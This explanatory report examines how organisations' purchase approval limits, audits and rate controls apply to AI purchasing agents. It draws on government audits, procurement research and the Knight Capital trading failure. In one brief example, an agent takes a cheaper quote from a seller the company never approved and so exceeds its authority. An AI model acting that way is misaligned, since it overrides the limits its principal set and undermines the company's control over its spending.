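# Spending authority for AI purchasing agents, and financial controls without human delay

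## How organisations authorise purchases, and what a purchasing agent does

An organisation controls its spending by deciding beforehand who may spend its money and checking afterwards what they did with it. Most give each employee a limit, send anything larger to a second person for approval and keep records for an auditor. Accountants call these arrangements internal controls. They developed around purchases made by people, who need minutes or days to find a supplier, fill in a form and pay. Software firms and card issuers now sell purchasing agents, which are AI systems that can choose, order or pay for goods and services on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's principal). An agent can complete the same steps in seconds. Only some of the old controls still work at that speed, and identifying them requires knowing how an ordinary purchase works.

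### One purchase, from request to audit

Suppose the manager of a support team wants twenty monitors at $360 each, a total of $7,200. Her company lets her spend up to $5,000 at a time without approval, so she needs approval for this purchase. She fills in a requisition, an internal request stating what she wants and what it should cost, and the finance director approves it. The purchasing department then sends the supplier a purchase order for twenty monitors at $360 each. Once the supplier accepts, the company is usually committed to the purchase, although it hasn't paid yet. When the monitors arrive, a warehouse clerk counts them and writes a receiving report. The supplier sends an invoice, accounts payable (the team that pays the company's bills) checks and pays it, and a bookkeeper records the payment. *Auditing the Acquisition & Payment Cycle*, a teaching page for auditing students,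 lists the same six steps: requisition, order, receipt, invoice, payment and recording. Some months later, an auditor may sample this payment and look for evidence that someone with the authority to approve it did so and that the amount was right.

Before paying an invoice, accounts payable performs a three-way match. The clerk compares the purchase order, the receiving report and the invoice, and pays only if they agree. The accountant Averkamp explains in *What is the three-way match?* that the purpose is to avoid paying an incorrect and perhaps fraudulent invoice. If the warehouse counted eighteen monitors and the supplier billed for twenty, the clerk withholds payment until someone has accounted for the missing two. Internal auditors at the University of Toledo use a checklist that covers not only quantities but also the supplier's name and code, the price, the arithmetic, the payment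 terms and any discount.

Software already does much of this matching, and companies choose how strict to make it. *Examples*, part of Microsoft's documentation for its accounting software, describes a controller who sets a looser two-way match (invoice against order, with no proof of delivery) as the default and allows prices to differ by 10%. A bookkeeper can then require the three-way match for particular items. Under a 10% tolerance, a $7,900 invoice would pass against the $7,200 order for monitors.

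The match also can't detect a purchase that nobody should have made, however its tolerances are set, because it only compares documents with one another. If a support team of six people orders twenty monitors, and the supplier delivers and bills for twenty, all three documents will agree, and only the approval at the start could have caught the mistake.

### Who may commit the money

The manager's $5,000 limit is part of the company's delegation of authority, its written rules on who may commit it to spending, for what and up to what amount. The $5,000 is her per-purchase limit, the largest single purchase she may make alone. For her it is also the approval threshold, the amount above which a purchase needs another person's consent. Many companies also set an aggregate limit, which caps total spending over a month or a year.

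People tend to remember how much a purchase approval allows and forget what it covers. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), from the payments trade news outlet PYMNTS, gives an example of why this matters for agents. A company approves a renewal with a named supplier, but the agent finds a cheaper quote from a different seller and takes it. The agent has stayed under the card's limit and saved money, but it has exceeded its authority because the company approved only the named supplier.

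The most convenient source for the general theory is *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually called the Green Book. It is published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The Green Book is written for federal managers, though GAO notes that local governments and nonprofits may adopt it as well. Private companies do not have to follow it, but its concepts are standard in accounting. GAO says that only people acting within their authority should authorise and carry out transactions, and calls this the main way to keep out invalid ones. Managers can grant the authority by signature or by attaching it to someone's computer login. For riskier transactions, they may ask for approval at several levels.

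A second principle, segregation of duties, is that no one party may request, approve, receive and pay for the same purchase. Four different people did these things for the monitors, so a manager who wanted to invent a purchase and pocket the money would have needed an accomplice. GAO acknowledges that the principle cannot rule out collusion. It also says that organisations with too few staff to split the work should use another control instead. Almost all organisations make a similar exception for small purchases. When the manager buys a $900 printer, she both requests and approves it. The company accepts this because $900 is not much to lose, but that reasoning does not necessarily extend to a thousand such purchases.

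Controls also differ in when they act. A preventive control, such as the director's approval, can stop a purchase before the company commits money, and a detective control, such as the auditor's sample, finds a bad purchase afterwards. The three-way match falls between the two because it comes before the payment but after the order, when the supplier may already have a good claim to the money. GAO treats timing as the main difference between the two types and notes that many checks can be either, depending on when someone performs them. It says managers should consider preventive controls first and, where they cannot put one in place, strengthen the detective controls and speed them up. It also says the value of a detective control depends on how quickly the correction follows.

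This theory doesn't require a human to make every approval. GAO's examples of preventive controls include automated approvals, which authorise transactions without human intervention. GAO says these can speed up lower-risk approvals, and that people should review whatever the software flags. So companies had software that could approve purchases well before they had purchasing agents. That software applied a fixed rule to a request that a person had written. With an agent, software may also have decided what to buy and from whom.

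### What agents do at the end of 2026

Most of the agents on sale prepare purchases and leave the commitment to a person. Ramp (2026), a US seller of corporate cards and finance software, announced a set in April that covers nearly every step before approval. One agent takes an employee's request in plain English, asks follow-up questions, fills in the form and catches breaches of policy before the request reaches an approver. Others check suppliers for the security, legal and finance teams, or write a negotiating brief ninety days before a contract is due for renewal, with price benchmarks and the number of paid seats in use. Another, open only to early customers, takes a description of the supplier wanted, researches the options, writes the request for bids, collects and scores the responses, and recommends a winner. *The Future Of Procurement* (2026), by the consultancy AlixPartners, similarly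 describes agents that can now do sourcing work on their own in minutes, from analysing past spending to comparing bids.

An agent like this doesn't spend money itself, but it has a lot of influence over what gets bought, because the finance director who approves the monitors now sees a form and a shortlist that software prepared.

Other agents can commit money well before anyone pays. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to settle binding supplier deals in volumes no human team could handle. Some agents now make payments too. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) describes Agent Cards, which the financial technology company Mercury introduced in August 2026. A person creates the virtual card, and the agent then completes purchases without anyone approving each one,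 within limits that it cannot raise. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said that customers had already been issuing ordinary virtual cards to their agents by hand. The card from Corpay, another payments company, also supports payments between machines in which no human starts the individual transaction, as The Paypers reported in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI agent payments*.

Sellers of these systems promise large savings. Ramp claims that its procurement customers save an average of 16% a year on what they pay suppliers and 46 hours a month of manual work. These are Ramp's own figures, and its announcement doesn't include a baseline for them. Buyers seem less impressed with AI's effect on prices. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 213 procurement executives in March and April 2026. MHL News' *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain* reports that 34% found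 AI very valuable for making their staff faster and more productive, but only 23% said the same of its effect on costs and other commercial results. The survey covered AI in general and only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so it doesn't refute Ramp's claims, but it suggests that the claim about hours is more reliable than the one about prices.

### How far companies let agents go

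*CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025), by PYMNTS's research arm, PYMNTS Intelligence, found that 52% of chief financial officers (CFOs) would let autonomous AI recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, and fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets. These figures are often cited in discussions of AI spending authority, and PYMNTS repeated them in coverage of agents' cards in November 2026. The survey covered 60 CFOs of US firms with at least $1 billion in revenue, so 52% is 31 people. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. The survey, conducted in the last days of October 2025, is also more than a year old and predates Mercury's cards by nine months.

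A bigger problem is that neither question was about buying anything. The 31 CFOs agreed to receive advice, and shifting money between budgets does not commit it to a supplier. The survey is better evidence of CFOs' attitudes to AI than of how they would handle purchases. In the same group, 43% expected large efficiency gains from AI that reallocates budgets, a larger share than would let it do so, so their reluctance can't come simply from doubting its usefulness. PYMNTS Intelligence's *CFOs Are Letting AI Into the Finance Function, Carefully* (2025), a companion to the survey, draws the line at decisions that involve outside parties or can't be reversed. A purchase always involves an outside party, and many purchases are hard to reverse.

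Newer surveys are larger, and they point to a gap between using AI and deciding what it may do. Gibson reports in *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (2026) that 18% of the organisations Gartner surveyed had fully defined when AI may act on its own and when a human must approve, the lowest score among the seven changes Gartner asked about. The gap is similar in accounts payable, where 67% of finance teams already ran AI and 39% had built the operating model to do so at scale, according to a report cited in O'Bannon's *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (2026).

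Estimates of how many companies use agents or AI in purchasing vary with the question:

- In AlixPartners' own survey of procurement chiefs, about 5% of organisations had AI fully deployed across procurement, and 60% were planning or piloting it.
- The consultancy Capgemini surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries about supply chains, a wider field than purchasing. MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* gives the share that had piloted or implemented agents as 22%, up from 16% in 2025.
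- Among US firms with at least $1 billion in revenue, 25% used generative AI somewhere between the purchase and the payment and another 48% were considering it, according to research cited in PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026).

In a Capgemini survey, the share of executives who expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years fell from 37% to 25% in a year, and 84% wanted people to keep the authority to validate AI's decisions. The fall is more interesting because consultancies that sell help with AI have some reason to find that companies are busy adopting it and badly prepared. Even in advertising, where computers have traded space with one another for years, 36 of 47 respondents to an IAB Europe survey either had no agentic system running day to day or had one that people still directed or planned alongside, according to Digiday's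 *58% of ad execs expect agentic buying to hit scale*.

None of these figures measures how much money agents commit without a person approving the particular purchase, which would matter most here. Most likely, more companies are using agents to prepare purchases, a minority let agents commit money, and most have not finished writing the rules for either. Older rules still apply to some of what agents do. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of CFOs require two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments, which would involve a person in many payments that an agent had prepared. It is less clear whether that procedure also covers an agent paying by card, and this probably differs between companies.

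### The manager gets an agent

The manager who wanted the monitors works under ordinary controls. She may spend up to $5,000 at a time on her own authority, and she makes at most three purchases a day. Her director reviews her purchases once a week. Her budget is $100,000 a month, and the finance department compares it with her actual spending only at month end.

Of these, only the $5,000 limit can stop a purchase before she makes it. The weekly review is a detective control. So is the budget, although it resembles an aggregate limit, because nobody checks it until the first days of the next month, when it can reveal that she overspent. The three purchases a day are not a control, because nobody wrote that number down as a rule and no system enforces it. She has a team to run and doesn't have time to make more.

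The company now gives her a purchasing agent. It has no team to run, and it can find a supplier, place the order and pay.

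## Why approval thresholds depend on human delay

When the manager bought her monitors by hand, several weeks passed between her request and the company's payment. Nobody planned most of that delay. The finance director had a full inbox, the supplier had to ship the goods, and accounts payable sends payments only on Fridays. Still, each wait gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake while it was easy to fix. Purchases under $5,000 don't need the director's approval, but they still go through the other waits, which is partly why the company can do without that approval.

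### What people can catch while they wait

Suppose the director takes two days to approve the requisition. Reading it takes five minutes, so the request spends nearly all of that time waiting. The manager can withdraw it without penalty during the wait. A colleague may tell her about a cupboard full of spare monitors, or she may remember that four of the twenty desks are being removed.

Delivery takes another week. The company has committed to the purchase by then, but a supplier that hasn't shipped yet will often accept a cancellation, and the warehouse can sometimes refuse or return what arrives. People are also much more likely to ask about twenty boxes in the corridor of a six-person team than about a line in a spreadsheet.

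The supplier then gives the company thirty days to pay. These terms are a form of credit, but they also let the buyer keep the money during any dispute about the goods. Withholding $720 for two missing monitors is much easier than asking for it back. The company then holds the invoice until its weekly payment run, when it pays everything due. Someone checks the list before it goes to the bank and can still remove a duplicate invoice for $7,200, which is easy to spot next to the original.

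On a company card, the delay for review comes after the payment. The bank sends a monthly statement, the cardholder matches it to receipts, a supervisor signs it, and the company can dispute a wrong charge within a fixed period. In one case from GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), a tyre company wrongly charged a US Forest Service card 91 times between July 2005 and March 2006, and neither the cardholder nor the supervisor noticed for nine months. The bank accepted disputes only within 60 days, so the agency could recover just $39,000 of $115,000.

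### Delays that nobody designed

Of these waits, only the dispute period was set with errors in mind. The company chose to require the director's approval, but it did not plan how long requests would wait in the queue. It also chose to have a supervisor review the card statement, but the reviews are monthly because the bank bills monthly. The other waits have ordinary commercial or clerical causes, and most of them disappear when an agent buys something digital with a card.

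| Wait | Why it exists | What remains when an agent buys a software subscription by card |
|---|---|---|
| Approval queue | The approver has other work | Nothing, if the price is under the limit |
| Delivery | Goods take time to pack and ship | Seconds |
| Payment terms | Suppliers offer credit to win business | Nothing, because the card pays at once |
| Weekly payment run | Paying in batches saves clerical work | Nothing |
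| Card statement | The bank bills monthly | Up to a month, plus the dispute period |

Even the deliberate controls can depend on people buying slowly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets one supervisor oversee at most 25 purchase card accounts, or 40 for staff who buy prosthetics, so that supervisors can review the charges in time. *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024), from the department's Office of Inspector General, found 14 prosthetics supervisors over their limit. They averaged 46 accounts each, not far over the cap, but together they were responsible for about 326,400 transactions in a year, or roughly 93 per supervisor per working day. A cap on accounts keeps the workload reasonable only if each account produces a reasonable number of purchases, which the policy doesn't limit.

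### Where a threshold comes from

Reviewing a purchase costs money, mostly in the reviewer's time, so a company should do it only when it expects to save more than it spends. Let c be the cost of one review, p the chance that the purchase is bad, d the chance that the reviewer catches a bad one, and x the amount. A review saves x only if the purchase is bad and the reviewer catches it, which happens with probability p × d. Reviewing is therefore worthwhile when

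p × d × x > c, or equivalently x > c / (p × d).

If a review costs $40, 2% of purchases are bad and reviewers catch half of those, the threshold is 40 / (0.02 × 0.5) = $4,000. On average, a review would save $9 on the $900 printer and $72 on the $7,200 monitors, so only the monitors are worth reviewing. If buyers are slightly more careful and 1.6% of purchases are bad, the threshold rises to the manager's $5,000.

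Few companies probably work this out explicitly, and those that tried would struggle because nobody knows p or d very well. If either is half as large as the company thinks, the right threshold is $8,000.

The formula also treats the whole price of a bad purchase as lost. In practice, the company recovers some of it by cancelling an order, returning goods or disputing an invoice. If it usually recovers half without any review, review saves only half as much and the threshold again doubles to $8,000. Waits before payment matter because they often give people a chance to catch mistakes. A company that set its limit at $8,000 because of those chances would need to cut it to $4,000 if they disappeared, even if its buyers made no more mistakes than before.

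The same trade-off arose when GAO asked the US Department of the Interior to make cardholders document requests and prior approval for small purchases. According to GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), the department refused because it expected the effort to cost more than it would save. GAO replied that the department could write broad advance approvals instead, which would make c smaller. The federal government has also raised the "micro-purchase" threshold, the limit up to which cardholders may buy without competing bids, from $2,500 to $3,000 in 2006 and to $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*.

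### When the formula stops working

The formula doesn't include the number of purchases, but the total loss a company accepts by not reviewing them grows with that number. At p = 2%, twenty purchases of $900 a month lose $360 on average, which a company may accept, but a thousand lose $18,000. Reviewing each purchase still isn't worthwhile, because a $40 review saves only $9. But it may now be well worth paying for a control that costs the same however many purchases there are, such as a limit on total spending. When the manager made three purchases a day, checking her total at the end of the month was usually enough.

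The formula also holds only if errors are independent, so that one bad purchase doesn't make the next more likely. That is roughly true of a person who occasionally types 200 for 20, but not of a buyer who keeps ordering the wrong thing because they misunderstood what to buy. Suppose a bad purchase, unless someone catches it, leads to nineteen more of the same size. Reviewing the first one then protects 20 × x, and the threshold for that review falls from $4,000 to $200. People repeat mistakes too, but slowly enough that a delivery or an invoice often arrives before the twentieth order.

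Finally, a threshold only works if x is the real size of the purchase. The manager could avoid the director by ordering ten monitors in the morning and ten in the afternoon, at $3,600 per order. This practice, called purchase splitting, requires a second order, and the clerk who receives two deliveries of the same monitors may well ask about it. Both deterrents are weak for software that can place ten orders as easily as one, and they are weaker for people than one might hope.

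### What auditors find on purchase cards

Some of the best public evidence on how people treat these limits comes from US government purchase cards, because the law requires inspectors general to assess them regularly. For its 2008 audit, GAO drew a random sample from almost $14 billion of card spending and asked agencies to prove that somebody had authorised each purchase and that somebody other than the cardholder had received the goods. An estimated 41% of transactions failed at least one of these tests, and an estimated 15% failed the authorisation test (confidence interval 8% to 23%).

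Purchases above $2,500 had to meet stricter rules but did worse than smaller ones: 48% failed at least one test, and 35% failed the authorisation test. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GAO also wanted evidence of competing bids for the larger purchases, and 10 of the 34 authorisation failures in its sample lacked it. Leaving those out would bring the 35% down to perhaps a quarter. Even so, the threshold evidently didn't guarantee that someone had approved the purchases above it.

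Purchases with missing paperwork can still be legitimate, though. When GAO repeated the exercise on 300 small purchases from fiscal year 2014, it found incomplete approval records for 22% and little sign of fraud. Most cardholders seem to buy roughly what they should, even when the records are incomplete. The frauds that did occur could last for years. One Forest Service employee wrote about 180 cheques to a partner over six years, averaging about $3,600 each and totalling $642,000, and her agency learned of it only from a whistleblower. Dozens of monthly reviews gave the agency time to act, but that time doesn't help if the reviewer approves purchases without checking them.

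Auditors also keep finding split purchases:

- At the US National Archives, a cardholder with a $5,000 limit paid one merchant $3,209.77 and then $2,584.94 a minute later, for a single truck shipment. Both payments were on the same requisition, so the cardholder was hardly hiding anything. The case appears in NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), which also notes that a 2019 recommendation to look for split purchases was still open.
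- In an older VA audit, 37 of 130 sampled purchases were splits. One cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and another 16 from the same vendor 22 minutes later, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The limit was $3,000.
- City auditors in Alaska found several splits around single-transaction limits, as the Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) reports.

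These examples don't show how common splitting is, because auditors often pick transactions that look suspicious. The National Archives sample, for instance, was 49 high-risk transactions out of 11,153. The best figure for a whole programme comes from VA OIG, which searched 6.5 million card transactions for days on which one cardholder spent more than the $10,000 threshold on one card. It found 12,144 such cases, worth over $188 million, or 3.4% of spending, but didn't check them individually. The count would include someone who bought $6,000 of dressings and $5,000 of chairs on the same day, and would miss an order split across two days, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

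Clumsy split purchases are easy to find because the person makes several payments with the same card at the same shop, a few minutes apart. VA OIG's *Spot and Report Purchase Card Fraud* (2025) tells staff to watch for repeated splits and for purchases that are routinely at or just below the threshold. But someone has to check for these patterns, and auditors usually do so long after the purchases.

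### Contracts that stop just short of the limit

Economists have studied the same behaviour on a larger scale. If a threshold had no effect on buyers, the number of contracts would change smoothly around it. A pile-up just below it, called bunching, suggests that buyers are adjusting contract values to avoid the stricter rules. But people also like round numbers, and thresholds are often round, so the rules may not explain all of the bunching.

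Colombia's thresholds avoid this problem because they depend on each agency's budget and rise every January with the minimum wage. For the smallest agencies, the limit for the simplest purchasing procedure was 36.4 million pesos in 2024 and 39.9 million in 2025. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, used public records from 2015 to 2026 to compare the number of purchases just below each agency's limit with the number that a smooth curve would predict. They found 49,631 more purchases than predicted, equal to 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the limit. This bunching moved with the limit each year, and they found none at the previous year's limit. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure on both sides of the higher limit for open tenders, showed no bunching there. In Chile, bunching disappeared at a threshold that the government abolished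 in 2024.

Little of the excess of purchases just under the limit seems to come from splitting larger orders. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño checked whether the agency had made another purchase from the same product family within 45 days. Purchases just under the limit were no more likely than other small purchases to have such a match, and only slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier (by 0.6 percentage points, on a base of 2.0%). Buyers who reduced somewhat larger purchases to fit under the limit can account for about 31% of the excess. The rest may have come from other purchasing routes, but the data aren't enough to tell. At the higher limit for open tenders, 46% of the bunched contracts ended up above the threshold because Colombian law lets agencies enlarge a contract after awarding it. A control that only searches for matching orders on the same day would miss most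 of this behavior.

Whether bunching below a threshold does harm depends on the country and probably on the quality of the rule. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that manipulated contracts in the Czech Republic were three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. In Colombia, contracts just under the tender limit drew 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7.0 just above it. In Italy, by contrast, *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) found that bunched projects had fewer bidders but finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. It covered public works by about 10,000 administrations between 2000 and 2005, with thresholds at €200,000 and €300,000. When a 2006 reform moved the thresholds, manipulation fell and results got worse. Many Italian officials seem to have been avoiding a rule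 that made their work worse, so some approvals may do more harm than good.

### The case against waiting

The best evidence for that possibility comes from Punjab, Pakistan. Each government office there has a procurement officer who collects quotes, chooses a supplier and takes delivery. The officer then sends the paperwork to the Accountant General, an independent federal agency that checks it before releasing the payment. The agency can keep asking for more documents, and the resulting delay is its main source of power over the officers.

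Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, tested what happens when officers depend less on that approval. They randomised 688 offices in 26 districts, of which 587 took part. One group of officers got more autonomy, another could earn bonuses for value for money, a third got both and the fourth carried on as before. Officers given autonomy received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash, roughly a tenth of an average office's budget, which they could spend without prior approval. The government also published a list of the documents that the Accountant General could demand for their other purchases. Auditors still examined the cash purchases after the end of the year, under the usual rules. The bonuses ranged from half a month's salary to two months', and three quarters of the officers in the scheme won one.

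The researchers compared prices across 21,183 purchases of 25 common goods, such as paper and cleaning products. They adjusted for the exact features of each item, so that a low price couldn't reflect a worse product, and visited offices at random to check the records. Autonomy lowered prices by 8–9% and had no detectable effect on the quality or quantity of what officers bought. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3%, an effect the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

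The effect was larger where approvals were slow. Unspent budgets lapse in June, so Bandiera and colleagues measured each district's delay by the share of purchases that the Accountant General approved in that month. Autonomy made no difference in districts where the share was below 22%, and it cut prices by up to 20% in the slowest ones. VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary for policymakers, puts the saving at around 15% where monitors tended to delay approvals. Bonuses, by contrast, lowered prices by 6% where approvals were quick and had no effect where they were slow. This comparison deserves less confidence than the average result because the researchers hadn't planned it in advance, and slow districts may differ from quick ones in other ways.

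Bandiera and colleagues think the Accountant General's power to hold up payments, whether out of corruption or inefficiency, was a bigger problem than suppliers charging extra for late payment. Those charges could explain the whole saving only if suppliers charged 242% annual interest for a six-month wait.

The result shows another gap in the threshold formula, which includes the reviewer's time but not the effect of review on the price. If review raises the price of a purchase by a fraction m, it is worthwhile only when p × d × x > c + m × x. In the earlier example, where p × d is 1%, the threshold doubles to $8,000 if m is 0.5%, and if m reaches 1%, review isn't worthwhile for a purchase of any size. The Punjab saving can't be used directly as m, because the experiment changed several things at once, but it is large enough to suggest that m sometimes matters more than c.

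The experiment gives companies with AI purchasing agents good reason to distrust slow reviews by people who gain nothing from a better price. It is much weaker evidence for letting agents buy unchecked. The Accountant General's review came after delivery, so it could not stop an officer from ordering the wrong thing. Officers were also buying what colleagues had asked for, and they feared for their careers if they broke the rules. The researchers roughly estimate that 62% of the benefit from autonomy came from changes in how much time officers spent on procurement. AI agents are not short of time, so much of that gain might not carry over to them.

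The amount at stake was also small. An officer who wasted all the cash would have cost the government about $1,000, a fifth of what the manager's agent may spend on a single purchase.

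## How fast losses grow when purchases take seconds

The manager's company never decided how much it was willing to lose if she started buying the wrong things, but its rules imply a figure. At three purchases a day of up to $5,000 each, a bad week could cost 3 × $5,000 × 5 = $75,000 before her director's weekly review. This is the company's exposure, the most it can lose before someone or something intervenes:

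exposure = purchases per unit of time × value per purchase × detection delay

Detection delay is the time from the first bad purchase until bad purchases stop. It includes the time people spend working out what went wrong and how to stop it, which can be longer than the time they take to notice the problem.

The manager's agent has the same $5,000 limit per purchase, but suppose it spends the full amount every ten seconds. It then spends $30,000 a minute. It reaches $75,000 in two and a half minutes, her monthly budget of $100,000 in three minutes and twenty seconds, and $900,000 in half an hour. The agent never breaks the limit, but most of the protection the limit seemed to give came from how slowly the manager bought.

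In a 40-hour week, the agent could make 14,400 purchases while she makes 15. To keep the exposure at $75,000 with a weekly review, the company would have to lower the per-purchase limit to about $5.20, which is too little to buy a monitor cable. It could instead keep the $5,000 limit and ensure it can stop the agent within two and a half minutes.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every purchase is bad, costs the maximum and can't be returned. A support team doesn't need something every ten seconds, and on most days its agent might buy no more than the manager did. But when an agent goes wrong, how much it buys may depend on the speed of the software and the suppliers' websites rather than on the team's needs, unless the company has set a rate limit, which caps spending or purchases per unit of time.

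### Why one agent's mistakes come together

Suppose only 2% of the agent's purchases are bad. In half an hour it makes 180 purchases, of which an average of 3.6 are bad, costing $18,000. If the errors are independent, the total is rarely far from that, and more than ten bad purchases would occur in only about one half-hour in a thousand.

The same 2% could also arise if the agent makes no mistakes in 49 half-hours out of 50, but misunderstands its task in the remaining one and makes 180 bad purchases. The average loss per half-hour is still $18,000, but one half-hour in 50 now costs $900,000.

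Most cases will lie somewhere between the two. For n purchases of value x, each bad with probability p, let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two of them. The standard deviation of the total loss, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average, is

x × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

In this example, it is about $9,400 when ρ is 0, $41,000 when ρ is 0.1 and $126,000 when ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation raises it a lot when there are many purchases, because ρ is multiplied by n − 1.

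Mistakes are probably somewhat correlated, because an agent usually makes each purchase with the same model, instructions and company data, so whatever caused the first mistake is often still there for the second. If the stock system wrongly reports that the company has no monitors, each new order for monitors looks as sensible as the last. An agent may also repeat an order because the supplier's confirmation didn't arrive and it assumed the order had failed. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a test of agents in simulated apps, notes that they may retry an action without checking whether it has already succeeded. Sometimes the app refuses the duplicate, but a shop has no reason to refuse an order that it can profitably fill.

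Language models can also repeat an error without any fault in the data. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when a model gives the same wrong answer in its default response and in 15 further responses generated with some randomness. A popular way to find mistakes is to ask the model again and distrust answers that vary, but this cannot catch a self-consistent error. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested models on known medical mistakes by presenting the same clinical situation in different forms. Models that applied concepts more consistently were also more likely to reproduce the mistake, even after adjusting for their medical knowledge. The pattern appeared when comparing models but not when comparing topics within one model, and medicine isn't purchasing, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason to doubt that consistency is always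 good in an agent that spends money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent behaves the same way across runs or whether there is a limit to how severe its errors can be.

Adding more agents doesn't spread the risk if they share the fault. Ten agents that run on the same model and read the same wrong stock figure can spend $300,000 a minute between them. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, show mathematically that a shared model keeps a group's worst losses above a minimum level, however large the group becomes. They describe their numbers as illustrative, so the result doesn't indicate how high that minimum is for any real company. Insurers call the same worry accumulation risk, meaning that many policies might pay out at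 once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists the few payment platforms through which agents move money as one source of this risk.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented case of software that kept buying is that of Knight Capital, a US broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In 45 minutes, its software built up unwanted positions on which the firm lost over $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

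Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old part of the router counted the shares bought so far and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using this code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest the old code without it. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old code's switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work because Knight didn't require a second person to.

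The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old code, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

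The loss averaged about $115 per execution. A company that reviewed only its large purchases would not have looked at any of these executions.

Knight had several controls that might have helped:

- From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff that named the router and an error in the old code. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they came in, and nobody acted on them.
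- The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order, so the account went past its limit by billions.
- Senior staff watched positions on a monitoring tool and saw the account growing at the opening. The tool could not stop orders. It also sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

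People noticed almost at once, and nearly all of the delay came afterwards. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old code as well and increased the losses.

Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one trading desk kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

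### What a broker must check before sending an order

Knight's failure led to the first enforcement case under the Market Access Rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange and requires two kinds of financial check before an order goes out (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because they duplicate earlier ones or exceed sensible limits on price or size, either singly or "over a short period of time", which covers a burst of small orders that would each pass alone.

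The broker must keep direct control of these checks, give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades and review the whole system every year. The reports can't replace the checks; Knight made the mistake of relying on its monitoring tool in that way.

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows a floor broker to check an order by hand if the broker takes it by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person. If any electronic system helps to carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic. The staff also expect a broker to be able to show that its threshold "meaningfully limits" what it could lose. The manager's $5,000 limit would fail that test once her agent started using it.

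Knight's disaster happened more than a year after the rule's main requirements took effect, so the rule alone was evidently not enough. According to *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, some firms still set thresholds that are unreasonable for their business or lack proper procedures for changing them during the day. Others rely on several separate control systems and never consider them together. A company could easily make the last mistake by giving its agents cards from three providers, each with its own limit.

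Procurement differs from share trading in ways that cut both ways:

- Shares have a public price, so a broker's software can tell at once that an order is far from the market. There is no such price for a consulting contract or a negotiated software licence. Duplicates are also harder to judge, because two teams may both really need the same chairs.
- Knight could sell its unwanted shares, and it lost about 7% of the value of its positions. A company that buys 180 useless software subscriptions may lose the whole price.
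- Exchanges can absorb millions of orders in an hour. Most suppliers would run out of monitors, or telephone the buyer, long before that. This helps less with gift cards, advertising or computing time.
- A broker's orders pass through a few systems that it controls. A company's purchases may go through cards, invoices and online marketplaces, so there may be no single place to add them up.

Knight's router was also much simpler than an AI agent, since it followed fixed instructions and repeated the same error exactly. An agent might notice that something was wrong and stop. It might also make purchases that look different but come from one misunderstanding, which a check for duplicates would miss.

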